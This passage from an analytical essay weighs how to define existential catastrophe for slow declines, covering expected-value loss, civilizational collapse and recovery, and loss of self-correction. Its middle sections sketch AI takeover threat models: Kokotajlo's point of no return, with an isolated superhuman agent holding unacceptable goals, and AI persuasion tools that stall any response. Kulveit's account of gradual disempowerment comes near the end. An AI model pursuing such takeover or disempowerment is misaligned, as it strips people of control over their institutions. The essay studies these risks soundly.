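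The number of catastrophes in a long decline is also unclear. At α = 50%, a 420-year decline includes three successive 140-year periods, each of which destroys more than half of the remaining value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were willing to count two catastrophes when people first fell under a regime and later lost their chance of escape, but those were identifiable events. In a gradual decline, the first period could start in any year, and each choice would give different catastrophes. It seems better to describe a single decline and report the total loss.

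### A decline that everyone expects

Another problem is that the more people expect a permanent failure, the less expected value is lost when it happens. Suppose the future is worth 100 if institutions hold and 10 if they fail permanently. If permanent failure is 10% likely, the expected value is 91, and the failure reduces it to 10, a loss of 89%. If permanent failure is already 90% likely, the expected value is only 19, and the drop to 10 is a loss of 47%.

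The world ends up in the same condition either way, but at α = 50% the failure is an existential catastrophe only if it was unlikely. At α = 90% it never is, because a future worth 10 is at most 90% worse than one worth 100. Greaves notes that, in general, if a bad outcome was already almost certain, its arrival does not count as an existential catastrophe, because it changes so little.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a cyberattack in 2040 brings down a society that years of AI-driven damage have made fragile. If permanent collapse was already 90% likely just before the attack, the attack destroyed less than half of the remaining expected value. Most of the loss had happened earlier, as the society became more fragile.

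That earlier loss may not register either. Suppose the chance of permanent failure rises from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Each step lowers expected value by 9, so the percentage loss grows from about 10% at the first step (91 to 82) to 47% at the last (19 to 10). People who asked after each step whether an existential catastrophe had just happened would correctly answer no every time, although together the steps destroyed 89% of the expected value.

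The measured loss of expected value depends on the starting date. For a sudden takeover, one can measure from just before the takeover. A slow decline has no such obvious starting point.

A fixed baseline would solve part of this problem. If everyone measured losses from 2020, for instance, a decline would not fall outside the definition just because people had gradually come to expect it. But the choice of year could change whether a decline qualifies. Suppose expected value was 60 in 1950, 100 in 2020 and 45 in 2100. The loss by 2100 would be 55% measured from 2020 but only 25% measured from 1950. For damage from AI, a date shortly before AI began to affect institutions seems the natural choice. Even then, someone who thought that institutions in 2020 were already 90% likely to fail, for reasons unrelated to AI, would start from an expected value of 19 and never find a loss of more than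 half.

We could also compare failure with its absence, instead of with the average of what people expected. The loss is then always 90%, from 100 to 10, however likely the failure was. But we would have to work out what would have happened if institutions had not failed. If the realistic alternative was a nuclear war that left the future worth 12, their failure only lowered the future's value from 12 to 10. That seems the right answer if we are asking how much damage the failure did.

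One can also keep the original definition and accept that an expected failure is not a catastrophe. Escaping it would then be an existential eucatastrophe, since expected value would rise from 19 to 100. Under either label, reducing the chance of failure by one percentage point adds 0.9 to expected value, whether that chance started at 10% or 90%. The foreseen decline is therefore mainly a problem for people who decide what to prevent by asking which events would be existential catastrophes. They might neglect a decline because it was so likely.

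### Three dates

In a slow pathway, long gaps can separate when a bad outcome becomes practically certain, when people discover this, and when they feel the harm. Ord dates a catastrophe by when the outcome becomes practically certain, so his estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years include disasters with delayed effects if the point of no return falls within that period. By this method, a risk estimate for this century could include a collapse that nobody feels until 2300.

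In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applies the same reasoning to AI. He defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. He thinks this could happen years before AI holds any political power.

In one scenario, developers have built a superhuman AI agent and kept it isolated, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals. Rival developers will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. It is already too late to prevent an AI takeover, even if the AI takes years to conquer the world.

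Other examples are closer to slow pathways. In one, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and improve faster than methods for making them safe, while the money they earn creates too much political opposition to slowing down. In another, AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risks seriously. In both examples, the chance to prevent a takeover could disappear before anything looks like one.

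The order of the dates varies:

| Case | When the outcome becomes practically certain | When people discover it | When people feel the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate disaster with a long delay | When people can no longer prevent it | Possibly well before the worst harm | Much later |
| Secret lock-in | At the takeover | Later, or never | At the takeover |
| Kokotajlo's isolated AI agent | When there is too little time to convince rivals | Possibly at once, but only by some people | Years later |
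| Case B, prosperity without control | When people lose the means to change their institutions | Perhaps when they first try to change them | Perhaps never |

Kokotajlo quotes Ord's advice to focus on "the time of action" rather than on when the disaster happens. In every case in the table, a society that waits for the harm before acting could miss its chance. In a secret lock-in, for instance, the harm begins on the day resistance becomes hopeless.

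Kokotajlo defines the point of no return by the influence of a particular group, people who work to reduce AI risk. They might lose all their influence while governments could still act, so this point can come before a bad outcome is unavoidable. Losing influence over a risk also doesn't make the risk high. If permanent failure is 20% likely and nobody can change that, the future is still worth 82 on average with the values used above, so most of its expected value remains.

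The opposite can happen too. Permanent failure might be 90% likely only because people are unlikely to act, even though they could easily prevent it. Expected value would be just 19, but the point of no return would not have been passed. A forecast that a decline will probably continue is therefore not evidence that it has become irreversible.

The date may also be vague, even in principle. Kokotajlo allows that influence over the future might disappear over several years instead of in one day, and that this process might have begun years ago. If so, a "point" of no return is a convenient simplification. One could define it as the day when a group has, say, a tenth of its present influence left, but nothing special would happen on that day. The idea is still useful for planning. Kokotajlo raises it when discussing career choices, where a plan that takes ten years to produce results is worth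 little if most of the influence will be gone in five.

The date of discovery can be just as indefinite. Convergence Analysis quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who described a world going wrong without "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that it has. His remark is about consensus, so some people might still notice early and fail to convince the rest, and others might disagree long after the outcome had become unavoidable.

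### Whether a vague boundary is a defect

Ord deliberately leaves the threshold for an existential catastrophe vague, saying only that the greater part of humanity's potential must be gone and that "very little remains". Convergence Analysis prefers to define an existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, because "destruction" alone could suggest that none is left. This wording makes clear that some potential can remain, but it is equally vague about how much must be lost.

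This vagueness seldom matters for sudden disasters. Extinction takes expected value from 100 to zero at once, so it makes no difference whether the boundary is a loss of 50% or 90%. In the decline of 5% a decade, however, more than half the value is gone after about 140 years, but 90% is gone only after about 450. For the roughly three centuries in between, whether the decline counts as an existential catastrophe would depend entirely on the choice of α.

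A concept can be useful even if its boundary is vague. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men clearly are and others clearly aren't. Vagueness becomes a problem when a decision depends on exactly where the boundary is. A forecasting question about existential catastrophe needs a rule for what counts as one, and so does an agreement that requires governments to act when one is likely. In these cases, people can set a numerical threshold and state openly that it is a choice.

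The boundary matters much less for deciding when to act against a slow decline. The decade when expected value falls from 51% to 49% of its original level is not especially harmful. In this example, the largest losses come in the earliest decades. If the future was originally worth 100, it loses 5 in the first decade, about 2.6 in the fourteenth and about 0.5 in the forty-fifth. Waiting until the decline was about to become existential would mean accepting most of the loss. A real decline might be steady for a long time and then suddenly worsen, in which case the worst loss would come late. The time to act would then depend on when the sudden drop came, which can't be worked out from a definition.

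### The dispute over a sharp category

The strongest practical reason for a sharp category is that it makes priorities simple. Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb, "maxipok", that people pursuing the general good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. People who follow it can compare policies by how much each reduces the chance of such a catastrophe.

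The philosopher William MacAskill has complained that people confuse "existential risk" with the risk of extinction. They may take a 20% existential risk to mean an 80% chance of survival, although humanity could survive an existential catastrophe. He also thinks the term fails to distinguish two quite different ways of affecting the future.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if there isn't one. The subscript x stands for the action and b for a baseline in which the person does nothing useful. If a catastrophe leaves the future worth nothing, the action changes expected value by

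(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The term on the left is the action's "existential impact", the effect of changing the chance of catastrophe. The term on the right is its "trajectory impact", the effect of changing how good the future is without a catastrophe. In the paper's example, a strong world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% worse. Its existential impact is +1 and its trajectory impact is −5, but Maxipok counts only the +1.

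The same formula shows what someone following maxipok could miss in a slow decline. Suppose there is a 5% risk of existential catastrophe, and that damaged courts and schools will leave the future worth 80 if humanity avoids one. A reform that raised this to 84 would have no existential impact, but its trajectory impact would be 3.8. Eliminating the risk instead would add 4, which is only slightly more, yet the reform would have no weight under maxipok.

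A sharp boundary can also produce strange priorities close to it. One policy might reduce a permanent loss from 52% to 49% of the future's value, while another reduces it from 49% to 10%. At α = 50%, only the first policy prevents an existential catastrophe, even though it saves 3% of the future's value and the second saves 39%. Such cases would be rare if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless.

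*Beyond Existential Risk* considers two arguments for this two-way division besides the one that good civilizations gradually become ideal. First, value might have a fairly low ceiling, so that nearly any happy and free civilization would come close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that suffering does not seem to have a corresponding limit, so futures could still range from good to extremely bad. Second, the best uses of resources might be over a thousand times better than most others, which would make nearly every future without them worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this claim, but they say that even if it is true, a future that several groups share could still fall in between.

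Maxipok could also be justified if everything short of an existential catastrophe eventually stopped mattering. The damage to courts and schools would then fade, and the reform's 3.8 would shrink to almost nothing. The paper argues that people who expect even global dictatorships to fade should try to prevent only extinction, a narrower aim than maxipok. It also argues that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, so some changes could last even if they destroyed much less than half of the future's value.

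One reply from defenders of maxipok is that a counterexample does not refute a rule of thumb, which should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than they would with another rule they might realistically use. The paper argues against a stronger claim, that in the most important decisions any action close to the best overall must also do nearly as much as possible to reduce existential risk. Bostrom's rule could be useful even if that claim were false.

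Defenders of maxipok can also argue that most permanent changes for the worse would leave less than a tenth of the future's value. If so, those changes would themselves be existential catastrophes, and maxipok would rarely overlook anything important. A loss that large is plausible under a world dictatorship with cruel aims, but much less plausible if courts remain somewhat slower and more corrupt than they would have been.

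Another argument for aiming only to prevent existential catastrophes is that it makes coordination easier. Rival governments can more easily agree that they don't want the world to end than agree on how it should develop, so this aim avoids most arguments about values. But the advantage is greatest for extinction and other outcomes that almost nobody wants. In a slow decline, governments may disagree about whether things are getting worse at all, and calling the possible end an existential catastrophe would not settle that disagreement.

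MacAskill and Assadi propose working instead on "grand challenges", which they define as events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This definition also sets a threshold, but overlooking a loss just below 0.1% matters far less than overlooking one just below 50%, which could mean ignoring almost half of the future's potential value. A decline of 5% a decade would be fifty times the 0.1% threshold after its first ten years. The disadvantage is that many more problems qualify, so people who adopted this category would still need a way to choose among them.

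## Collapse without recovery

Estimates of expected value depend on how good various futures would be, which nobody can observe. Collapse looks easier to recognise, because anyone can check whether power stations run and hospitals have medicine. But to judge whether a society has recovered, we have to decide what must return, to what level and by when.

### What has to recover

Sienicki and Sienicki define civilizational collapse as a large and lasting fall in the capacities that today's global civilization depends on, such as political organization and technology. They set no numerical threshold. Anyone who uses the definition must choose which capacities matter, measure how far they have fallen, and state how much restoration would count as recovery.

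These functions can recover separately. Population might return to its old size while industry does not. Farms might feed everyone in a world without science. A country could also rebuild its industry but not its institutions, for example under a government that bans independent research.

Writers also disagree about what level of development counts as recovery. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, complains that people who study the far future use "recovery" for anything from restoring industry to building a space programme that could settle other worlds. Even "present-day technology" is an unclear target, because a rebuilt civilization would probably develop technologies in a different order. It might, for example, have electric windmills long before antibiotics.

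*How long until recovery after collapse?*, part of a continuing literature review on societal collapse, explains that recovery time depends on how complex the society was, how much it lost and what level people hope to regain. Returning from hunting and gathering to village farming is a different task from rebuilding a global industrial economy.

Definitions of collapse differ just as much. In 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez defined it as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, transport and effective government, at the same time for more than six months. This definition would include a seven-month total failure followed by a full return to normal, but exclude a three-century decline in which those systems kept working at half their former capacity. The decline would be much closer to what people fear from a slow pathway.

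Sienicki and Sienicki call a collapse irreversible only if people permanently lose the capacity for a viable human future and this loss destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential. Because this definition depends partly on lost potential, Torres's transhumanist and anarcho-primitivist would apply it differently. It is also unclear whether humans themselves must recover, since Sienicki and Sienicki cite work by Baum and colleagues (2019) on civilization's long-term trajectories that allows for humanity's descendants or other successors to carry civilization on.

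Failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that a collapse is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a claim of permanence needs evidence about why restoration would remain unavailable. A long delay is some evidence of permanence, but it can be weak. Suppose a collapse has a 20% chance of being permanent, and that if it is not, recovery takes 1,000 years on average, with the same chance each year until it happens. After 500 years without recovery, the probability of permanence would have risen only to about 29%. After 3,000 years, it would be about 83%.

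A probability of recovery also depends on its starting point. If some use of AI has a 20% chance of causing a collapse, and half of such collapses would be irreversible, the chance of avoiding an irreversible collapse is 90% beforehand but only 50% once a collapse has happened. Either figure could be reported as the chance of avoiding permanent loss, so Sienicki and Sienicki ask analysts to say which event they are assuming.

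### How prehistoric populations recovered

The most systematic evidence on past recoveries concerns population. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared 154 downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, assuming that more dated remains from a period mean more human activity. They combined each region's dates into a curve and counted a downturn wherever it fell significantly below simulations of an exponentially growing population.

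The median downturn lasted 98 years, but 29 downturns lasted more than 500 years. In one that began in the Near East about 8,200 years ago, activity took 2,070 years to reach its lowest point. Only about a third of the downturns reduced activity by more than half.

Most recoveries were substantial but incomplete. By the end of the downturn, activity had regained 90% of its earlier level in 40% of cases, but in 86% it had not regained all of it. Riris and colleagues score each recovery as

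2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Here b is the level of activity at the start of the downturn, x is the lowest level and e is the level at the end. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The median score was 0.64, which means regaining about 78% of what was lost. For example, a region where activity fell from 100 to 40 would have recovered to about 87. Often another downturn began before a region could regain the rest.

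With a target of 90%, most of these populations had not recovered when their downturns ended, yet humanity as a whole kept growing over the same 30,000 years. Applying a strict target to each region would have given a misleading impression of humanity's prospects.

The study also found that populations with more frequent downturns resisted them better and recovered more fully. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors learned more about their land and strengthened the networks they used to share knowledge. The finding is in tension with Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which repeated small disruptions weaken society.

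However, part of the association could come from how Riris and colleagues calculated frequency. They divided the number of downturns so far by the length of the current one, which gives short downturns a high frequency, and short downturns are probably shallow too. Even if disturbances did strengthen prehistoric farmers, AI could cause a kind of disturbance that damages people's ability to learn from it.

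The evidence is of little use for judging whether a modern collapse would be permanent. None of these populations was industrial, and each downturn affected only one region, so people elsewhere could resettle the land or trade with the survivors. Radiocarbon dates also indicate only population size, not whether a population kept its political system or technical knowledge, which are harder to restore.

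### Whether anyone would survive

Society can recover from a collapse only if people survive it. Rodriguez examined whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She considered three hypothetical catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the world's population, leaving about 4 billion, 800 million and 800,000 survivors. She assumed that the two deadlier ones would also destroy infrastructure and disrupt the climate.

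She thought extinction was exceedingly unlikely in the mildest case, very unlikely after 90% of people had died, and still fairly unlikely after 99.99% had. She estimated that it becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A few hundred people might be enough to repopulate the Earth if they could find food and stay in contact.

Survivors' prospects depend largely on what Rodriguez calls the grace period, the first one to ten years, when they could live on stored food while they learned to produce their own. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition, who were strong and well equipped, died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already know how to live without industrial agriculture. If a catastrophe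 killed half the population, she would expect more than 50 million survivors to have the necessary knowledge, skills and resources.

A simple calculation shows why extinction would be difficult. If 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 100,000 instead, with the same 99% chance, the chance of extinction is about 45%. Rodriguez finds a 99% chance of dying out implausible for the larger groups.

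The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A local drought fits this assumption, but a new pandemic might reach every group. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills every group, extinction is at least 10% likely however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation underestimates the risk when fates are linked, and describes her work as a first step. Some of its main sections rest on only a few hours of research.

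### Whether survivors would rebuild

In another draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez asked whether the survivors' descendants would regain modern technology. The draft draws heavily on research by Haydn Belfield and Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding civilization. She published it more than two years later with a warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. By then, she thought permanent technological stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when she wrote the draft.

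She started from a pessimistic case in which people lose both industry and farming. Farming seems the easier of the two to regain. People in several isolated regions started farming after the climate became mild and stable about 11,700 years ago, so the development of farming probably did not depend on a rare accident.

It is harder to judge whether industry would return after a collapse, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. It may have required very unusual conditions, or trade may have let other countries copy Britain before they had time to industrialise independently. Some scholars think the Roman Empire or Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, educated inventors and a culture of innovation.

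Rodriguez assumed that an agricultural society has a constant chance of industrialising each year. She estimated that if half of all reruns of history produced industry as early as it actually appeared, industrialising would usually take 500 to 30,000 years, with a best guess of 10,000. If only a tenth did, the average wait would be 90,000 years. She then assumed that surviving books, machines and knowledge would make rebuilding 3 to 90 times faster, which gave a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic one of 1,000 to 33,000.

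From these times, she calculated a 97% to 99.99% chance that humanity would recover. She compared the time people would need with the risk of a natural disaster killing everyone, which she put at 1 in 870,000 a year. Over 100 years, that risk is about 0.01%. Over 33,000 years it is nearly 4%, slightly more than the 3% implied by her lower estimate. Even if people needed 250,000 years, roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* took to reach technological society, they would have about a 75% chance of avoiding natural extinction.

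But the estimate of 97% or more assumes that people will rebuild if they survive long enough, which someone worried about permanent collapse would doubt. If there is a 20% chance that something would hold survivors back forever, the chance of recovery cannot exceed 80%, however rare natural disasters are. The estimate is therefore mainly useful for answering the worry that rebuilding would take too long.

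### What could hold survivors back

If one society rebuilds, it can trade with the others, teach them or conquer them. An obstacle therefore makes a collapse permanent only if it stops every group of survivors from rebuilding for as long as humanity exists.

**Depleted fuels and ores.** Bostrom suggested that a later civilization might be unable to reach our present level if we had already used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. The shortage would affect survivors everywhere, and new coal takes millions of years to form. Metals are less of a concern because survivors could salvage them from ruined cities.

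Rodriguez expects scarcer resources to slow rebuilding, but leftover engines, generators and other goods to speed it up. Phosphorus, which she considers the hardest main fertilizer ingredient to obtain, is still abundant enough that it should not seriously limit farming for several centuries.

Whether a shortage of fuel would prevent industry altogether depends partly on why Britain industrialised. If cheap coal was essential, the shortage could be a lasting barrier. If a large market for goods was enough, people might build a slower-growing industry on wood, water and wind. A slow decline could leave survivors worse off in this respect than a sudden one, because people might burn the remaining accessible fuel and wear out their machines before the collapse.

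**Lost knowledge.** Rodriguez thinks rebuilding would become much harder once everyone who remembers how the old systems worked has died. Still, the basics of productive farming are fairly simple. People can get potassium from wood ash and nitrogen from manure, rotate their crops and make hand tools. She thinks one farm worker could then support five other people, close to the efficiency British farming reached before industrialisation. More advanced fertiliser requires sulfuric acid, which is difficult to make but needs only common materials.

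Lost knowledge could delay recovery for a very long time, and people who had relied on AI for their skills might start with less knowledge. But humanity first discovered all of it without books or ruins to learn from, so the loss would be permanent only if something prevented people from discovering it again.

**A damaged climate.** Rodriguez expects the cooling after a nuclear war to last a decade at most, but extreme global warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years. She says this is probably the main reason she became more pessimistic. If farming became much harder than it was for the first farmers, people might remain without advanced technology for millennia.

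An obstacle to recovery must be global and long-lasting, and warming fits that requirement better than lost knowledge does. But because regions differ, warming would have to make farming impractical almost everywhere to prevent recovery. Kemp (2023) warns that climate change is hard to separate from other ecological damage, so an analysis limited mainly to climate is likely to be conservative. In the prehistoric data, populations recovered slightly less well from downturns with environmental causes, but the difference between types of cause was far from statistically significant.

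Rodriguez expects violent conflict over supplies soon after a collapse. Survivors might also avoid one another for fear of disease, which would make it harder to pool skills or maintain a viable population.

Fighting over supplies, or wars on the scale of those in Kasirzadeh's scenario, could destroy early attempts to rebuild. But to prevent recovery permanently, the fighting would have to continue everywhere for thousands of generations. That is hard to imagine among scattered communities that cannot attack one another over long distances, and easier to imagine once they regain that ability. Conflict may therefore threaten a civilization that has nearly recovered more than one that has just begun to rebuild.

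These obstacles could also combine. People might be able to adapt to a hot climate if they had cheap fuel, or manage without cheap fuel in a mild climate, but not cope with a hot climate and a lack of cheap fuel together. Rodriguez's time estimates do not model this interaction.

### Kasirzadeh's reply about interconnection

Kasirzadeh considers a historical objection to her hypothesis. Civilizations have collapsed many times, but none of these collapses caused human extinction or prevented humanity from recovering. Accumulating harms from AI might therefore cause another terrible collapse without being existential.

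She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilization. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world. In her 2040 scenario, cyberattacks on power grids also have global effects, which she says no earlier collapse had.

History offers limited reassurance, because a record of regional collapses is weak evidence about what would happen after a global one. It is also unsurprising that the record contains no permanent global collapse, since there might be no historians left after one.

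COVID-19 spread rapidly between countries, but most of the economies it disrupted were working again within a few years. International connections helped, since many countries obtained vaccines that others had developed. Anyone arguing that interconnection makes a collapse permanent would have to explain how it would keep people from rebuilding after the connections had broken.

At least two things partly explain this. One is that a global collapse leaves nobody outside it to help. When a society collapsed in the past, people in unaffected regions could preserve its knowledge, trade with the survivors or move into the empty land. The other is specialisation. Rodriguez notes that most industries get the goods and services they need from all over the world, so a region might keep its factories but be unable to run them.

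Both would slow recovery, but it is less clear that they would prevent it. The people who first developed farming in separate regions had no outside civilization to help them. A region that could no longer make computer chips might still make ploughs, and later steam engines, without having to restore the global economy all at once.

Breaking the connections also benefits survivors. Rodriguez argues that as the population falls and people form scattered groups, the failure of one group becomes less likely to affect the rest. The links that spread a financial crash or a computer virus might make the world very fragile before the collapse, but they would no longer exist afterwards, so the remaining communities would be fairly independent.

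Dartnell's views show that someone can think civilization is fragile without expecting a collapse to be permanent. According to Rodriguez, he is among those who think civilization could collapse even if half the population or fewer died. Supporters of this view often point to fragile links in the global economy. But Dartnell has also written a book on how survivors could start again.

The reply would be stronger if the cause of the collapse persisted afterward. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes AI-powered networks of hijacked devices that can attack power grids. If they attacked every new grid that people built, they might prevent recovery as well as cause the collapse. But those networks also need electricity and working computers, so a collapse deep enough to destroy civilization could disable them too. Anyone who claims they would survive has to explain who or what would maintain them.

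Kasirzadeh's reply makes a worldwide collapse more plausible and past recoveries less reassuring, but it does not explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

### Case C

In Case C, civilization recovers from a collapse, but with worse prospects than before. The collapse counts as an existential catastrophe if those prospects are sufficiently worse, and that threshold depends on how likely recovery was.

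For simplicity, suppose the future is either good or worth nothing, and the chance of a good future before the collapse is 60%. After the collapse, civilization has a 90% chance of recovering, and without recovery the future is worth nothing. If a recovered civilization has the same 60% chance of a good future, the overall chance after the collapse is 90% of 60%, or 54%, so the collapse reduces expected value by a tenth.

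If the chance after recovery is only 30%, the overall chance is 27%, and expected value has fallen by 55%. The collapse then passes a loss threshold of 50%, even though people will probably recover from it. In general, the fraction lost is

1 − R × (g₁ / g₀)

where R is the chance of recovery, g₀ is the chance of a good future before the collapse and g₁ is the chance of one after recovery. With R at 90% and g₀ at 60%, other values of g₁ give the following results:

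| Chance of a good future after recovery | Overall chance after the collapse | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67.5% | 12.5% gain |
| 60% | 54% | 10% loss |
| 45% | 40.5% | 32.5% loss |
| 30% | 27% | 55% loss |
| 6% | 5.4% | 91% loss |

If a collapse has a 90% chance of recovery, the loss exceeds 50% only if the recovered civilization's chance of a good future is below about 33%. For the collapse to count as existential at the stricter threshold of a 90% loss, that chance must be below about 7%.

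The definition allows the case in the first row, though it may seem perverse. People who had lived through a collapse might build safer institutions, and their descendants might avoid mistakes that the earlier civilization was about to make. But the collapse could still have killed billions of people. An increase in expected value would not make those deaths acceptable, and a small chance of such an increase would be a poor reason to risk a collapse.

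However, Rodriguez suggests that if recovery takes longer than a lifetime, people might lose some of modern society's values along with its technology. She expects surviving norms and institutions to help people rebuild, but considers this more speculative than her claims about materials and knowledge. Even if those norms sped up industrialisation, they might not protect people from tyranny or war afterwards.

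The studies of recovery provide almost no evidence about whether the future after a recovery would be good. Riris and colleagues measured past activity, and Rodriguez asked whether people would survive and rebuild. In the example, such evidence could help to justify the 90% chance of recovery but not the 30% chance of a good future afterwards. Yet most of the loss comes from the drop in that second chance from 60% to 30%. If recovery were certain, the loss would fall only from 55% to 50%. If recovery remained 90% likely but the chance of a good future afterwards returned to 60%, the loss would fall to 10%.

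The collapse criterion could include Case C if we set a higher target for recovery, such as requiring that civilization's prospects be as good as they were before. But checking this would require estimating the value of possible futures rather than counting people or factories, so the criterion would lose the main advantage it seemed to have over one based on potential.

Sienicki and Sienicki use a less demanding target, the capacity for a viable human future, which a civilization with a 30% chance of a good future might well meet. They allow that a recoverable collapse can still coincide with another existential outcome, such as permanent disempowerment. This exception covers a rebuilt world under inescapable rule, but it does not obviously cover one that has worse odds of a good future and no single feature that makes it a catastrophe.

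### Whether "unrecoverable" is a useful category

Even a probably recoverable collapse can destroy most of the future's expected value, so the category "unrecoverable" may be unnecessary. Arepo argues for this in two ways.

The first argument is that supposedly unrecoverable states actually end in early extinction. If humanity can never regain advanced technology, it stays on Earth and dies out much sooner than if it had settled other planets. On this view, nearly all of the lost value comes from fewer people living over fewer years, and very little from poorer lives in the meantime.

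This argument works only for someone who thinks most of the future's value lies in space. A person who hopes for a long and happy future on Earth would care a great deal about how people lived during those remaining years. Arepo concedes that the argument does not cover a totalitarian government that rules the universe until it ends. It does not cover Case B either, because people there might live just as long as they otherwise would have and lose only their control over institutions.

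Arepo also argues that recovery is a matter of probability, so no natural boundary separates recoverable states from unrecoverable ones. Whatever label an event gets, someone choosing what to work on would still have to estimate how likely it is, how much it would reduce the chance of a good future, and how easily people could prevent it. Arepo suggests that even the 2008 financial crisis may have slightly raised the risk of early extinction, and finds it hard to imagine a collapse so hopeless that people should give up on a very good future.

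This seems right for setting priorities. Kemp also doubts that existing definitions of "existential" are useful for assessing catastrophic risk, and thinks it is not sensible to ask simply whether climate change is an existential threat.

However, a collapse is either permanent or not, even if we are uncertain which. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish an outcome from its probability. A 5% chance of recovery describes what we know about a collapse. In some cases, there may be a specific reason, such as a ruined climate, why people could never recover. If so, finding and removing that reason might do more good than refining the estimate further.

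Recovery is also a useful intermediate step in estimating the chance of a good future. One could estimate the 27% chance in Case C directly, but an estimate is easier to check when its parts are separate. An archaeologist or an engineer might be able to judge whether people would rebuild farming and industry, while a political scientist might be better able to judge what they would do next.

Treating recovery as the end point can understate the risk of permanent failure. Arepo points out that a rebuilt civilization could collapse again, perhaps many times, before it became secure. Suppose each collapse has a 90% chance of recovery, and each recovered civilization is equally likely to become secure or collapse again. Humanity then has about an 82% chance of eventually becoming secure after the first collapse. The chance of permanent failure is about 18%, but an analyst who looked only at the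 first recovery would put it at 10%.

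## Loss of the capacity for self-correction

A civilization that keeps correcting its mistakes can eventually escape most bad situations, including ones nobody foresaw. Under the self-correction criterion, a decline becomes existential once society can no longer correct its mistakes. A decline can meet this criterion without a collapse, and assessing whether it does so does not require estimating the value of the future.

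### The parts of self-correction

To correct an error, people have to notice that something is going wrong, and enough of them have to agree that it is an error rather than, say, an acceptable tradeoff. They also need the authority to change course and the means to do it, such as money, officials and technical skill.

Suppose a government uses an AI system to decide who receives disability benefits, and it wrongly turns many people away. Nobody will notice the errors unless someone checks the refusals. Even then, politicians may disagree about whether those people deserved help. If parliament agrees that they did, a long-term contract may still forbid it to alter the system. Even with full authority to change it, the government may have dismissed its caseworkers ten years ago and have nobody left who knows how to assess a claim.

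Correction requires all four parts, so modest damage to each can add up to a large loss. If each part works 90% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, society corrects about 66% of its errors. If each works 70% of the time, society corrects about 24%.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued for organising politics around the correction of errors. Because any way of choosing rulers will sometimes produce bad or incompetent ones, he thought it better to ask how to design institutions that limit the damage they can do than to ask who should rule, as political thinkers had since Plato. He distinguished governments that people can remove without bloodshed, for example by voting, from those they can remove only by a successful revolution. In policy, he likewise preferred small reforms, whose effects people can check, to plans for remaking a whole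 society, which change so much at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result.

Popper's argument assumes only that everyone makes mistakes and that people should be able to undo them with little harm, so it doesn't depend on voters being wise. But a society whose government fails his test can still recover. Revolution can also correct errors, though violently and unreliably, and people have overthrown many tyrants. For the loss to be existential, revolution and every other means of recovery must fail too.

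### How AI could remove people's influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take away both peaceful and violent means of correction, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their premise is that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but are not guaranteed to. For example, governments have revoked rights within a few years, and ideologies have driven people to genocide.

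They think that two things keep these systems serving people. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other, which is easier to overlook, is that the systems need people in order to function:

- **The economy.** Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output has gone to workers for over a century. Businesses have to make what people will buy, and they have to pay people to make it.
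- **The state.** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and they can refuse orders.
- **Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them.

It is hard to measure how much of people's influence comes from being needed because, as Kulveit and colleagues say, nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people. Their closest evidence comes from "rentier states", whose governments are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The evidence is suggestive, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions may therefore survive when a government comes to depend somewhat less on its citizens,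 although Norway's still relies heavily on taxing them.

Next, AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. AI could eventually do both. Firms that kept people in charge would then lose business to firms that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival governments. People would also have less reason to train for work they expected AI to take over, so their skills might disappear before AI had fully replaced them.

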